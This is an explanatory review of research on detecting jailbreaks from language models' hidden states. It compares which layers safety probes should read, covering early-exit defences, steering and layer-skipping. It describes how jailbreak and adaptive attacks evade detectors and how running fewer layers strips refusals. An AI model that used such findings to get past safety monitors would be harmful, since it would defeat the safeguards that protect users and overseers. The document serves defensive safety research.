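None of the 750 jailbreaks was an adaptive attack, and all three models date from 2023. For two of the attacks, the researchers generated at least 75 prompts per question and kept the successful ones where possible, which raised the attacks' success rates against undefended models. The August 2025 revision, *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the ICONIP conference, still gives the reduction as roughly 85%.

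### The selection problem

Zhao and colleagues chose to rely on the earlier layers because of an experiment on two models. At each layer, they trained a prototype classifier and a small neural network on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts that the model had refused, then tested both on harmful prompts that the model had answered. Up to layer 12, accuracy was above 80% on both models, but classifiers in the later layers did much worse. The researchers took this as evidence for their idea that jailbreaks drift towards harmless prompts in the later layers.

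This accuracy covers only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts were chosen by how the model responded to them. It refused every one in the training data and answered every one in the test. A classifier could therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in training by detecting either harm or the coming refusal. If it had learned to detect refusals, it would miss the test prompts even if their hidden states still contained clear signs of harm.

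To see how this can happen, suppose a late layer's hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 5 before a refusal and −5 before an answer. The harmful prototype is then (1, 5) and the harmless one is (0, −5). A jailbreak that the model is about to answer has the hidden state (1, −5), which is at a cosine distance of 1.92 from the harmful prototype and 0.02 from the harmless one. The classifier therefore labels it harmless, even though its first number correctly marks it as harmful.

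Real models have some of this structure. EEG-Defender reads the hidden states at the last position before the reply, which other researchers found mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. The change in hidden states that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. A late-layer classifier trained on refused prompts would detect refusal far more easily than harm.

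Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, saw a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew one boundary between safe and unsafe requests and another between unsafe requests that the model refused and those it answered. The two boundaries were nearly at right angles in the deeper layers. In the early layers all three kinds of request were mixed together, the opposite of what EEG-Defender's account would predict. However, they drew these boundaries on a two-dimensional summary of the hidden states, which may have obscured some early differences.

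Probes also score higher at later layers in studies that label prompts only by harm, regardless of how the model responded. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports probe accuracy rising from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones, on a collection that included attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which covers the same Vicuna model as EEG-Defender, a probe separated plain harmful prompts from similar harmless ones with an AUC of 0.643 at layer 8 and 0.933 at layer 16.

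None of these experiments repeats Zhao and colleagues' measurement without the selection, which would require training each layer's classifier on both refused and answered harmful prompts, then testing it on new prompts of both kinds. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the first dozen layers generally contain the clearest evidence of harm.

In the first of two relevant checks, Zhao and colleagues counted votes from all 32 layers of Vicuna instead of the first 24, while keeping the share of harmless requests answered at about 90%. Average attack success rose by 5%, so including the last quarter of the layers weakened the defence somewhat, but it still worked. The prototypes still came from refused prompts, so this check has the same selection problem.

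In the second, they built the harmful prototypes from all the harmful prompts, including those that Vicuna had answered. Attack success rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 89.00% to 84.67%. They suggest that adding jailbreaks moved the harmful average closer to the harmless one.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. With the broader prototypes, attack success fell from 19% to 6% for optimised strings and from 30% to 1% for the rewriting attack that had been the most successful, but rose from 0% to 61% for an automated attack that produces fluent prompts. A single averaged prototype cannot represent every kind of harmful prompt well, and adding examples of some jailbreaks can make others harder to detect.

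The selection problem weakens the explanation more than the defence. A developer who has only refused prompts to learn from may well get better results from the earlier layers, because classifiers there are less likely to detect an upcoming refusal instead of harm. But those results don't show that the later layers no longer represent the harm.

### An unsuccessful re-test, and later designs

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) rebuilt EEG-Defender on Vicuna 7B and tested it on new data. It missed 82% of text jailbreaks and flagged 77% of harmless texts. Flagging 77% of all texts at random would have caught about 77% of the jailbreaks, while EEG-Defender caught only 18%.

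Their version averaged the differences between the two distances over the 24 layers instead of counting votes as the original did, so a few layers with large differences could outweigh the rest. It also built the harmful prototypes from all attack prompts, including those the model did not refuse, much like the variant that did worse in the original paper.

The threshold probably caused much of the trouble. Azov and colleagues chose it so the detector would flag at most 0.1% of a set of harmless prompts. Nearly all the text prompts in that set were exam questions, while the harmless texts in the final test included general instructions and hotel reviews. PIShield, another detector that reads hidden states, flagged every harmless text in the same test. It was possible to tell the jailbreaks from the harmless texts, since GPT-4.1 Mini, working from the text alone, missed 7% of the jailbreaks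 and flagged almost no harmless texts. The result is therefore good evidence that thresholds and prototypes can fail when the harmless prompts change, though it is poor evidence about EEG-Defender's original votes.

At each layer, Azov and colleagues' own detector finds the stored prompts whose hidden states are most similar to the new prompt's and calculates what share of them are attacks. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. The version built on Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, missed 39% of the text jailbreaks but flagged only 0.5% of the harmless texts.

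*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) proposes a compromise between storing one average and storing thousands of prompts. The method first retrains the model that produces the representations, so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. It then clusters the prompts within each class and makes a prototype for each cluster. A new prompt's score depends on its distance from the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest harmless one. To be detected, an unusual jailbreak only has to resemble one cluster of harmful prompts, and adding a new cluster doesn't shift the others.

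Defences that read hidden states can also work well without an early exit. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares several kinds of defence and finds that the most effective is a hidden-state guard, which cut attack success to nearly zero for nine of eleven attacks. The guard screens prompts in a separate pass through a model, so its success supports using hidden states but not EEG-Defender's choice of layers or its voting rule.

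*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses early exit differently, in a detector that judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are harmful. A probe on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, worked best at layer 22, where it scored 80.9, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A detector that combined several layers scored 85.3 when it stopped at layer 22, compared with 86.2 when it used the whole model.

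Because this model only classifies records, its developers can delete the 14 layers above layer 22. It stops at layer 22 for both harmful and harmless records. EEG-Defender can't drop its later layers because the model needs them to answer harmless requests.

### Changing course instead of stopping

Several later designs detect harm inside the model but let the computation continue with a correction. Han and colleagues' system, SafeSwitch, uses two small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply with it. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

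p(unsafe reply) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

Suppose a request has a 0.95 probability of being harmful. If the model has a 0.2 probability of complying, the product of the two probabilities is 0.19 and SafeSwitch does nothing, since the model will probably refuse on its own. If the probability of complying is 0.9, the product is 0.86 and SafeSwitch steps in. SafeSwitch therefore separates harmfulness from compliance, two signals that EEG-Defender's training data mixed together.

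When the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds a second matrix, R, to the model's output matrix W:

P(next token) = softmax((W + R)·h₃₂)

Han and colleagues trained R on refusals that include an explanation, so the model writes a refusal suited to the request instead of a stock sentence. In their tests, this cut harmful replies by about 80% on two safety benchmarks. The model still runs all its layers. Han and colleagues also found that their classifiers were more accurate at deeper layers.

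*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) makes the correction at an inner layer. Its system, SaP, learns a set of linear constraints that enclose a "safe" region of hidden states. For each new word, SaP runs the model up to a chosen layer and checks whether the hidden state is inside the region. If it is outside, SaP looks for the smallest change that would bring it back, applies that change and runs the remaining layers.

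They trained SaP on examples from the three most effective attacks for each model and tested it on nine attacks. The models kept their original scores on a test of general knowledge, and fewer attacks succeeded than with most of the other defences. An ordinary neural network classified examples more accurately than the limits did (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama 2), so the case for SaP depends on how well it corrects hidden states rather than detects harm.

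Other designs push the hidden state towards refusal, and differ mainly in how they avoid doing so for harmless prompts. Among those *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes, CAST applies the push only when the hidden states match a harmful pattern, while AdaSteer varies the push's strength using separate measures of harm and refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) calculates the push from the hidden state itself, and the result is close to zero for harmless prompts. A false alarm in EEG-Defender always ends in a refusal, but a weak push may leave the answer to a harmless request almost unchanged.

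However, later layers can undo a correction made at an earlier one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that adding the harm direction to hidden states at layer 10 made words of refusal more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had vanished by the output. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that decide which layers to run for each token. In six combinations of prompt and layer, changing a single later decision turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer, even though a probe could already detect harm in the intermediate layers. Stopping early avoids this problem because no later layer runs.

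## Which layers should a safety head read?

No depth works best for every model and every kind of harm, so developers have to test each model to find its most useful layers. Combining several layers usually works better than reading one, but often by only a few percentage points, and improving the classifier can help more than choosing better layers.

Designs vary widely in which layers they read. EEG-Defender counts votes from the first three-quarters of the layers. The Hidden State Filter reads only the last layer, and ALERT reads only the fourth. MLPM and Sentinel each select some layers, and SIREN uses all of them.

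### What each depth offers

The main advantage of reading an early layer is speed. A detector at layer 4 of a 32-layer model can stop a request after an eighth of the layers have run. A detector at the last layer can act only after the prompt has passed through all 32, though it can still stop the request before the user sees any of the reply.

Later layers should contain more information about meaning. According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, early layers mostly represent the form of the text, such as word endings and punctuation, middle layers combine words into meanings, and late layers represent the text's purpose. If a request hides its purpose behind several innocent-looking steps, signs of harm should build up from layer to layer. That would explain the steady rise in the harm signal between layers 8 and 32. Harmless prompts showed no such drift, so a detector could measure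 how the signal changes with depth instead of its strength at one layer.

Reading several layers helps if they miss different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they always miss the same attacks, the extra layers add nothing. False alarms also accumulate. If each layer independently flags 5% of harmless prompts, a system that refuses whenever any layer flags a prompt will refuse 14% of them. MLPM, Sentinel and SIREN avoid this by combining the layers into a single score.

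### The last layer

In *HSF*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Hidden State Filter, which concatenates the last layer's hidden states for the final few tokens of the prompt and passes them to a small neural network. The model refuses if the network's score is above 0.5. They trained the filter on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests. For Mistral 7B, which had weaker safety training than Llama 2 7B, they added examples in jailbreak templates.

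They tested it with six existing attacks on 100 AdvBench requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 56% to 98% of the time on Mistral and up to 44% on Llama 2. With the filter, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time on Mistral or 1% on Llama 2. A last-layer detector can therefore work well against attacks fixed in advance.

The results depended heavily on how many tokens the filter read. On Llama 2, an attack that hides the request in nested stories succeeded 0% of the time when the filter read seven tokens, but 60% with six and 66% with eight. Both of these are higher than the 44% without any defence. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make an attack more successful, so the rates with the filter may be the share of prompts that got past it, not the share that produced harmful answers.

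Qian and colleagues used seven tokens for Llama 2 in their main test and do not describe a separate set of attacks for choosing that number. Testing on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the filter's AUC on them was above 0.998 at every setting.

They also reduced the last layer's hidden states to two dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests then formed separate groups in three chat models but not in a model trained without refusals. The last layer may therefore separate requests partly by whether the model is about to refuse them.

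### The fourth layer

In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained their detector without any jailbreaks, using only plain harmful requests and harmless ones of similar form and topic. They wanted it to be able to catch new kinds of jailbreak.

To choose a layer, they averaged the hidden states of each prompt's tokens in Llama 3 8B, then used symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts differed at each layer. The divergence is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ more. It peaked at layers 3 and 4.

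That is weak evidence that the fourth layer is the best place for a safety head. It comes from one model, one collection of prompts and one attack, and jailbreaks can differ from harmless prompts in ways unrelated to harm. A large separation also doesn't guarantee accurate detection. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the most accurate linear probes were not the ones with the greatest geometric separation between groups.

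ALERT's results depended more on what it read inside the layer. In the second step of each layer, after attention, the model calculates two lists of numbers and multiplies them position by position:

x = c ⊙ g

Lin and colleagues call c the context features and g the gating features. If a position has a large value in c but a value near 0 in g, multiplying the two values removes most of the signal. A further calculation turns x into the layer's contribution to the hidden state.

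They looked for positions where harmful prompts differed from harmless ones but resembled jailbreaks. For each position, they compared a group's average with the harmful average:

RD = |average(group) − average(harmful)| / standard deviation(harmful)

A useful position has an RD above 1 for harmless prompts and below 1 for jailbreaks. The researchers found many such positions in the context and gating features but none in the ordinary hidden states. The most useful positions in the two lists also overlapped no more than chance would predict. For example, only about 1% of all positions are in the top 10% of both lists. Multiplying the lists therefore tends to weaken the signal.

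ALERT reads both lists before the multiplication. It gives less weight to tokens that lie far from the averages for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, so strange text in a jailbreak counts less than the request itself. Two small classifiers score the weighted averages of the two lists, and ALERT averages their scores.

In tests on Llama 3 with AdvBench requests, a classifier that read the fourth layer's ordinary hidden states was 49%, 65% and 94% accurate on three attacks, where guessing would score about 50%. With context and gating features, accuracy rose to 94%, 98% and 99%. Adding the token weights raised the lowest figure to 98%. The comparison covered only the first and fourth layers, so it is stronger evidence for which features to use than for which layer to read.

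Across three collections and three attacks, ALERT averaged 96% accuracy on Llama 3, 90% on Vicuna and 94% on Mistral. The next-best detectors scored 76%, 80% and 56%, although some of them normally need jailbreak examples to set their thresholds. The researchers did not aim the attack called "Adaptive Attack" at ALERT.

### Combining several layers

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called MLPM. Like EEG-Defender, it compares a new prompt with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt at each layer. It reads the output of the layer's second step at the prompt's last token and uses a different measure of distance from EEG-Defender's.

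Some of the numbers in that output vary widely among ordinary prompts, so a large difference in one of them means little. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new prompt's list of numbers and μ is the centre of a group. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies within the groups and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks differences in directions where prompts usually vary a lot and enlarges them where prompts vary little.

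Suppose there are only two numbers, with the harmless centre at (0, 0) and the harmful centre at (4, 3). Within each group, the numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 respectively. A new prompt at (0, 2) looks harmless because its straight-line distance is 2 from the harmless centre and 4.1 from the harmful one.

In this simple case, Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by its standard deviation. The distance to the harmless centre is √(0² + 2²) = 2, and the distance to the harmful centre is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. The prompt now looks harmful, because a difference of 2 in the second number is more unusual than a difference of 4 in the first.

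MLPM turns the distances to the harmful centre (d₁) and the harmless centre (d₀) into a probability of harm:

P = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

For the example, P is 0.64. (The published formula omits the minus signs, which would make the more distant centre the likelier one.) MLPM then combines the probabilities from all L layers:

score = sigmoid(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_L P_L)

Training penalises large weights, which reduces many weights to exactly 0. Suppose three layers give probabilities of 0.64, 0.30 and 0.90, and have weights of 3, 0 and 2. The middle layer has no influence because its weight is 0. The weighted total is 3.72 and the score is 0.98. With the same weights, a prompt with a probability of 0.10 at every layer would still score 0.62, so the developer would have to set the threshold well above 0.5.

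Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a public collection of plain and jailbreak prompts, and tested it on eight collections. The table gives the average F1, out of 100.

| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Straight-line | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
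| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

With only the last layer, switching to Mahalanobis distance improved the score by 6 to 10 points. Adding more layers after that improved it by only 0.6 to 3.4 points. The extra layers helped more on WildJailbreak, where the test prompts are all adversarial. They raised the score from 91.2 to 94.7 on Llama, from 89.0 to 93.7 on Mistral and from 88.0 to 92.0 on Qwen3.

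MLPM gave most weight to middle layers in Mistral, Llama and Qwen3, roughly where Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy signal also peaked. In OLMo 2 it favoured the final layers. The best single layer also varied between prompt collections. A low weight doesn't prove that a layer lacks information, because the penalty can remove a layer that only repeats what another provides.

A small subset of layers worked better than either one layer or all of them. But Anthropic found that its own probes worked better with all layers than with fewer. The benefit of extra layers probably depends on how a design combines them.

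SIREN, described in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), selects individual numbers from every layer. It averages a text's hidden states across all its tokens and trains a linear probe at each layer, with a similar penalty on large weights. In each layer, it selects the numbers with the largest weights, adding more until they account for a chosen share of the layer's total weight. The researchers call these numbers "safety neurons".

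SIREN multiplies the selected numbers from each layer by

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. If three layers scored 70, 78 and 79, their values of α would be 0, 0.89 and 1, so the weakest layer would drop out. A small neural network then reads the remaining numbers together, which allows it to use combinations that no single layer's probe could detect.

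Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on prompts and replies from seven public collections and tested it on held-out examples from the same collections. Probes on middle layers did better than those on the last layer, with the best scoring about 79, and joining the layers added about 8 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, SIREN's average F1 was 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3, a guard model built from the same base. SIREN had the advantage of training on examples from each test collection, but it also did better than guard models on a collection of reasoning records it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

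### Layers that make different mistakes

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives the most direct evidence that different layers fail on different prompts. The researchers trained a probe at every layer and tested the probes on harmful prompts altered in 16 ways, for example by adding text that framed the content as acceptable or by changing the form of the sentence.

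In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, framing text placed before the request had little effect on detection in early layers but reduced it sharply in deeper ones. Framing text after the request mainly affected the middle layers. No layer detected every kind of change well.

To choose its layers, the Sentinel detector first discards those whose probes have a low AUC, then records how each remaining layer's scores vary across the different kinds of change. Starting with the most accurate layer, it adds another only if that layer's pattern of scores differs enough from those already chosen. This procedure selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, and eight layers ranging from layer 1 to layer 32 in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B.

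The final classifier joins the hidden states from the chosen layers and passes them through a network of 100 hidden units, rather than averaging the probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, five layers of 4,096 numbers give 20,480 inputs and about 2 million parameters, and every version has fewer than 5 million. The exact choice of layers wasn't critical. In one test, replacing the chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%.

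Liu and colleagues report detection accuracy above 94% under attack, while the accuracy of other methods dropped by 32%. Sentinel scored lower on I2P, a collection of prompts for image generators, with 88.0% using Qwen2.5-7B and 88.6% using Qwen3-4B.

The training data also made the task easier. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images, and the harmless examples were 1,000 AI-written sentences about pleasant scenes at home. A classifier could often separate these by vocabulary, which may explain why detection was already strong after one layer. Three of the main test collections also contain prompts for image generators, so they resemble the training data.

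Sentinel did much worse on a more varied collection called Labelled, where its accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was 84%. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that Sentinel wrongly flagged about 96% of the harmless ones. A detector that flagged everything would have been just as accurate. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, Sentinel caught 25% of harmful texts with Llama 3.1 8B and 5% with Qwen3-8B.

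Sentinel was 91% accurate on a collection of fixed jailbreak prompts, compared with 67% to 72% for three other detectors that use a model's internals. In a separate test, adaptive attacks always evaded a single-layer version of Sentinel but evaded the full version at most 58% of the time. This supports the idea that layers with different weaknesses are harder to evade together.

### Why the findings differ

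The five designs differ in more than depth, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Design | Layers | Tokens | Jailbreaks in training | Attacks in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Filter | Last | Last few of the prompt | For Mistral | Six, fixed in advance |
| ALERT | Fourth | Whole prompt, weighted | None | Three, fixed in advance |
| MLPM | Selected by training | Last of the prompt | Yes | Fixed collections |
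| SIREN | All, weighted | Whole prompt or reply, averaged | Some | Fixed collections |
| Sentinel | Five to eight, spread out | Last of the prompt | Only to choose layers | Fixed collections and an adaptive test |

The choice of harmless prompts affects which layers look best. If the harmless prompts concern different subjects from the harmful ones, an early layer can separate the two sets by their words. Later layers have a clearer advantage when the two sets are closely matched, as in the earlier test of Vicuna.

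A late-layer classifier can miss jailbreaks if it is trained only on plain harmful requests, most of which the model refuses. The same selection problem affected EEG-Defender's comparison of layers. This problem is a reason for reading early layers in a detector like ALERT, which is trained without jailbreaks. It could also explain why Qian and colleagues added jailbreaks to the last-layer filter's training data for Mistral, which answered most attacks, but not for Llama 2, which resisted more of them.

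Even within the same models, the best depth depends on what the labels measure. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Probes for harmful behaviour had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.95, highest around layers 32 to 48. Probes for the models' self-assessments had AUCs above 0.9 from layer 8 onward.

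The best layer to read may also depend on the kind of harm. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* found that, in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, representations of self-harm were clearest in the last 3% to 7% of the layers. A direction that separated the groups in an early layer did not separate them in late ones, so a developer can't simply move a trained probe to another depth.

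A head trained on harm labels may detect more than harm. MLPM's F1 on XSTest was 76 with the base version of Llama 8B and 97 with the chat version. Safety training apparently made it much easier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. Some of that improvement may come from detecting signs that the model is about to refuse, which would make the head less reliable if someone later weakened the model's refusals.

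The best way to read a layer also depends on whether the head sees a prompt or a reply. In a long harmful reply, the harm may be spread over many tokens, so SIREN's average can capture it. In a prompt that surrounds a short harmful request with other text, an average can dilute the signal. Liu and colleagues found that averaging across tokens gave 33% accuracy on one collection, about 60 points lower than reading the last token did. For MLPM, the drop was only 1.7 to 3.3 points. But Doda found that the harm signal in some jailbreaks had faded by the last token, so reading only that token can miss it.

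A fair comparison of layers would train the same classifier at every layer, using the same tokens and labels. It would include jailbreaks that the model refused as well as ones it answered, and test the classifiers on attacks absent from the training data. None of the five studies makes that comparison.

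## Is a model that answers from a shallower layer harder to attack?

A model that answers from a shallower layer is sometimes harder to attack, but the direct evidence comes from one experiment on two models, and only one of them clearly benefited. The shallow version of that model also did much worse on ordinary tests, so it may have given fewer harmful answers because it was less capable overall. In other experiments, safety-trained models refused fewer harmful requests when they ran fewer layers.

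The main experiment concerns early exits built for speed, which write the reply themselves and involve no safety head.

### How Balcony adds exits to a model

An inner layer can't simply replace the last one, because the output matrix W fits the last layer's hidden states. Earlier methods addressed this by retraining the whole model. Each inner layer then had to both prepare its output for the next layer and produce an answer, and the full model became less accurate.

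Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, left the original model unchanged and added one new layer at each exit. For an exit at layer 15, the calculation is

P₁₅(next token) = softmax(W·B₁₅(h₁₅))

Here h₁₅ is the hidden state at layer 15, B₁₅ is the added layer followed by a step that rescales its output, and W is the model's own output matrix. The added layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer, which already works with W.

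Training then makes the exit imitate the full model. For each position in a text, it compares the two next-word distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P₃₂(v) log(P₃₂(v) / P₁₅(v))

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, and the full model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An exit that gave them 0.6 and 0.4 would have a divergence of 0.23, and one that gave them 0.85 and 0.15 would have 0.01. Training adjusts only the added layer, so each exit learns independently of the others.

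Jamialahmadi and colleagues trained the exits on 31.5 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the amount Meta used for Llama 3 8B. A version of that model with about half the parameters ran 1.9 times as fast, but its average score on five tests fell from 74.3 to 63.2. A version with about 70% of the parameters ran 1.4 times as fast and scored 71.6.

The training text was Cosmopedia V2, a collection of AI-written educational material. An exit learns to copy the full model's refusals only if the training text includes cases the full model would refuse, and this collection probably contains few of them.

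### The attack experiment

Najmuldeen and Mousavi built Balcony versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with exits at layers 15, 18 and 21. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench, a similar collection, and optimised attack strings against each exit and the full model. A judge model classified the replies as harmful or not.

| Model | Answers from layer | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
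|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 4% | 2% | 0.310 | 0.519 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 12% | 0% | 0.614 | 0.581 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 | 12% | 12% | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 (full) | 28% | 28% | 0.621 | 0.792 | 0.777 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 36% | 46% | 0.369 | 0.630 | 0.617 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 (full) | 44% | 54% | 0.409 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

The last three columns show scores on multiple-choice tests, measured without an attack. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy covers school science.

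With 50 requests per collection, 4% is two successful attacks and 2% is one. Even so, the difference on Llama 3 is too large to put down to chance, since attacks succeeded on 3 of 100 requests at the shallowest exit and 28 of 100 on the full model. On Llama 2 the difference was only four requests in each collection, which could easily be chance. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are "consistently more robust", but their results support that only for Llama 3.

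The search also made less progress against shallow exits. Its error measure, which falls as an agreeable opening to the reply becomes more likely, ended about three times as high at layer 15 of Llama 3 as for the full model. But the search stopped after 150 steps, so a string that works may still exist even where it found none.

### Harder to attack, or less able to answer?

A model can only give a harmful answer if it can give a competent one. Llama 3 scored 0.310 on MMLU at layer 15, compared with 0.621 at full depth and about 0.25 for guessing among the four options. A model that loses most of its knowledge by exiting early may be unable to give usable instructions for anything, harmful or not.

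The exit at layer 18 looks like better evidence of real resistance. It scored almost as well as the full model on MMLU, while attacks succeeded on 12% of HarmBench requests and no AdvBench requests. But its scores on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy were about 0.2 below the full model's.

These tests may also underestimate the loss. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to rank the given options, but a useful harmful reply may need hundreds of suitable words in a row. In the original Balcony tests, the half-size version of Llama 3 lost 5.5 points on WinoGrande, which offers two options, and 16.7 on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

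Najmuldeen and Mousavi repeated the multiple-choice tests with the attack strings added, and most scores barely changed. They argue that reduced ability under attack therefore can't explain the lower attack success rates. This shows that the strings didn't damage the exits, but the exits were already less able without them. They also accept that Llama 3's resistance at shallow exits is closely tied to its low ability there.

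The comparison between the two models only partly supports that explanation. At layer 15, Llama 2 did better than Llama 3 on five of the six tests and was also much easier to attack, as one would expect if ability were the main factor. But Llama 3 exiting at layer 18 had a slightly higher average score than Llama 2 exiting at layer 15 (0.585 against 0.557), and far fewer attacks on it succeeded, so something other than test performance must also matter.

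The Llama 3 exits may have been poorly trained. Najmuldeen and Mousavi say training can't explain the difference between the models because both models used the same exits, data and objective. But their layer-15 exit on Llama 3 scored only 63.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while Jamialahmadi and colleagues reported 75.0 for a version of about the same size. The two papers' scores for the full model were almost identical (80.6 and 80.1), as were those for the smallest Llama 2 exits (74.2 and 73.5). A better-trained exit on Llama 3 might be easier to attack.

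It is also unclear whether the models had any safety training. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call the original models safety-aligned in one place and "pretrained" in another. Their WinoGrande score for the full Llama 2 model, 69.1, matches the Balcony paper's score for the ordinary pretrained version, which suggests that they used base models rather than chat models.

If so, the attacks had few refusals to overcome. In Qi and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama 2 7B usually complied with harmful instructions even without an attack. Najmuldeen and Mousavi don't report how often their models gave harmful answers without the attack strings, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured success came from them.

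### Running fewer layers can remove refusals

Models with safety training also risk losing their safety behaviour when they exit at a shallow layer. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pass text through the same block of layers several times. The operator can choose the number of passes, or loops, without changing the model. The researchers used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and discarded garbled replies before scoring.

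They also tested Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model without loops, by cutting its layers.

| Model | Depth used | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped with | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Full | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Half | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Quarter | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
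| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Full | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Quarter | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full | 80.3% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Half | 93.8% | 98.4% | 6.2% | 0.8% |

At half depth, the smaller Ouro model kept most of its ability in maths but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often as at full depth. Qwen3-1.7B seemed slightly safer at half depth, but only because it could hardly answer anything. Harmful replies alone would not have revealed this, which is why the Balcony experiment needed a matching test of long, harmless answers.

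Azizi and colleagues also found that, at a quarter of full depth, refusal had fallen further than maths ability in all three Ouro models they compared, but the difference was statistically clear in only one. A probe for harmful requests still performed almost as well at that depth as at full depth. On Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after all four.

Other ways of saving computation have similar effects. *SafeDepth* reports that a Llama model gave harmful replies to 8.33% of harmful requests from WildJailbreak at full depth. With two methods that skip layers for individual tokens, the rate rose to 41.67% and 31.25%. When skipped layers were restored one at a time, some made the replies safer and others made them less safe, so safety doesn't depend only on how many layers run.

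*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines small models with layers permanently removed. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before the removal and 29–51% after it, depending on the model family. In the Qwen model, further training that included safety examples restored the original refusal pattern, including the refusal of about half of harmless prompts. After further training without those examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

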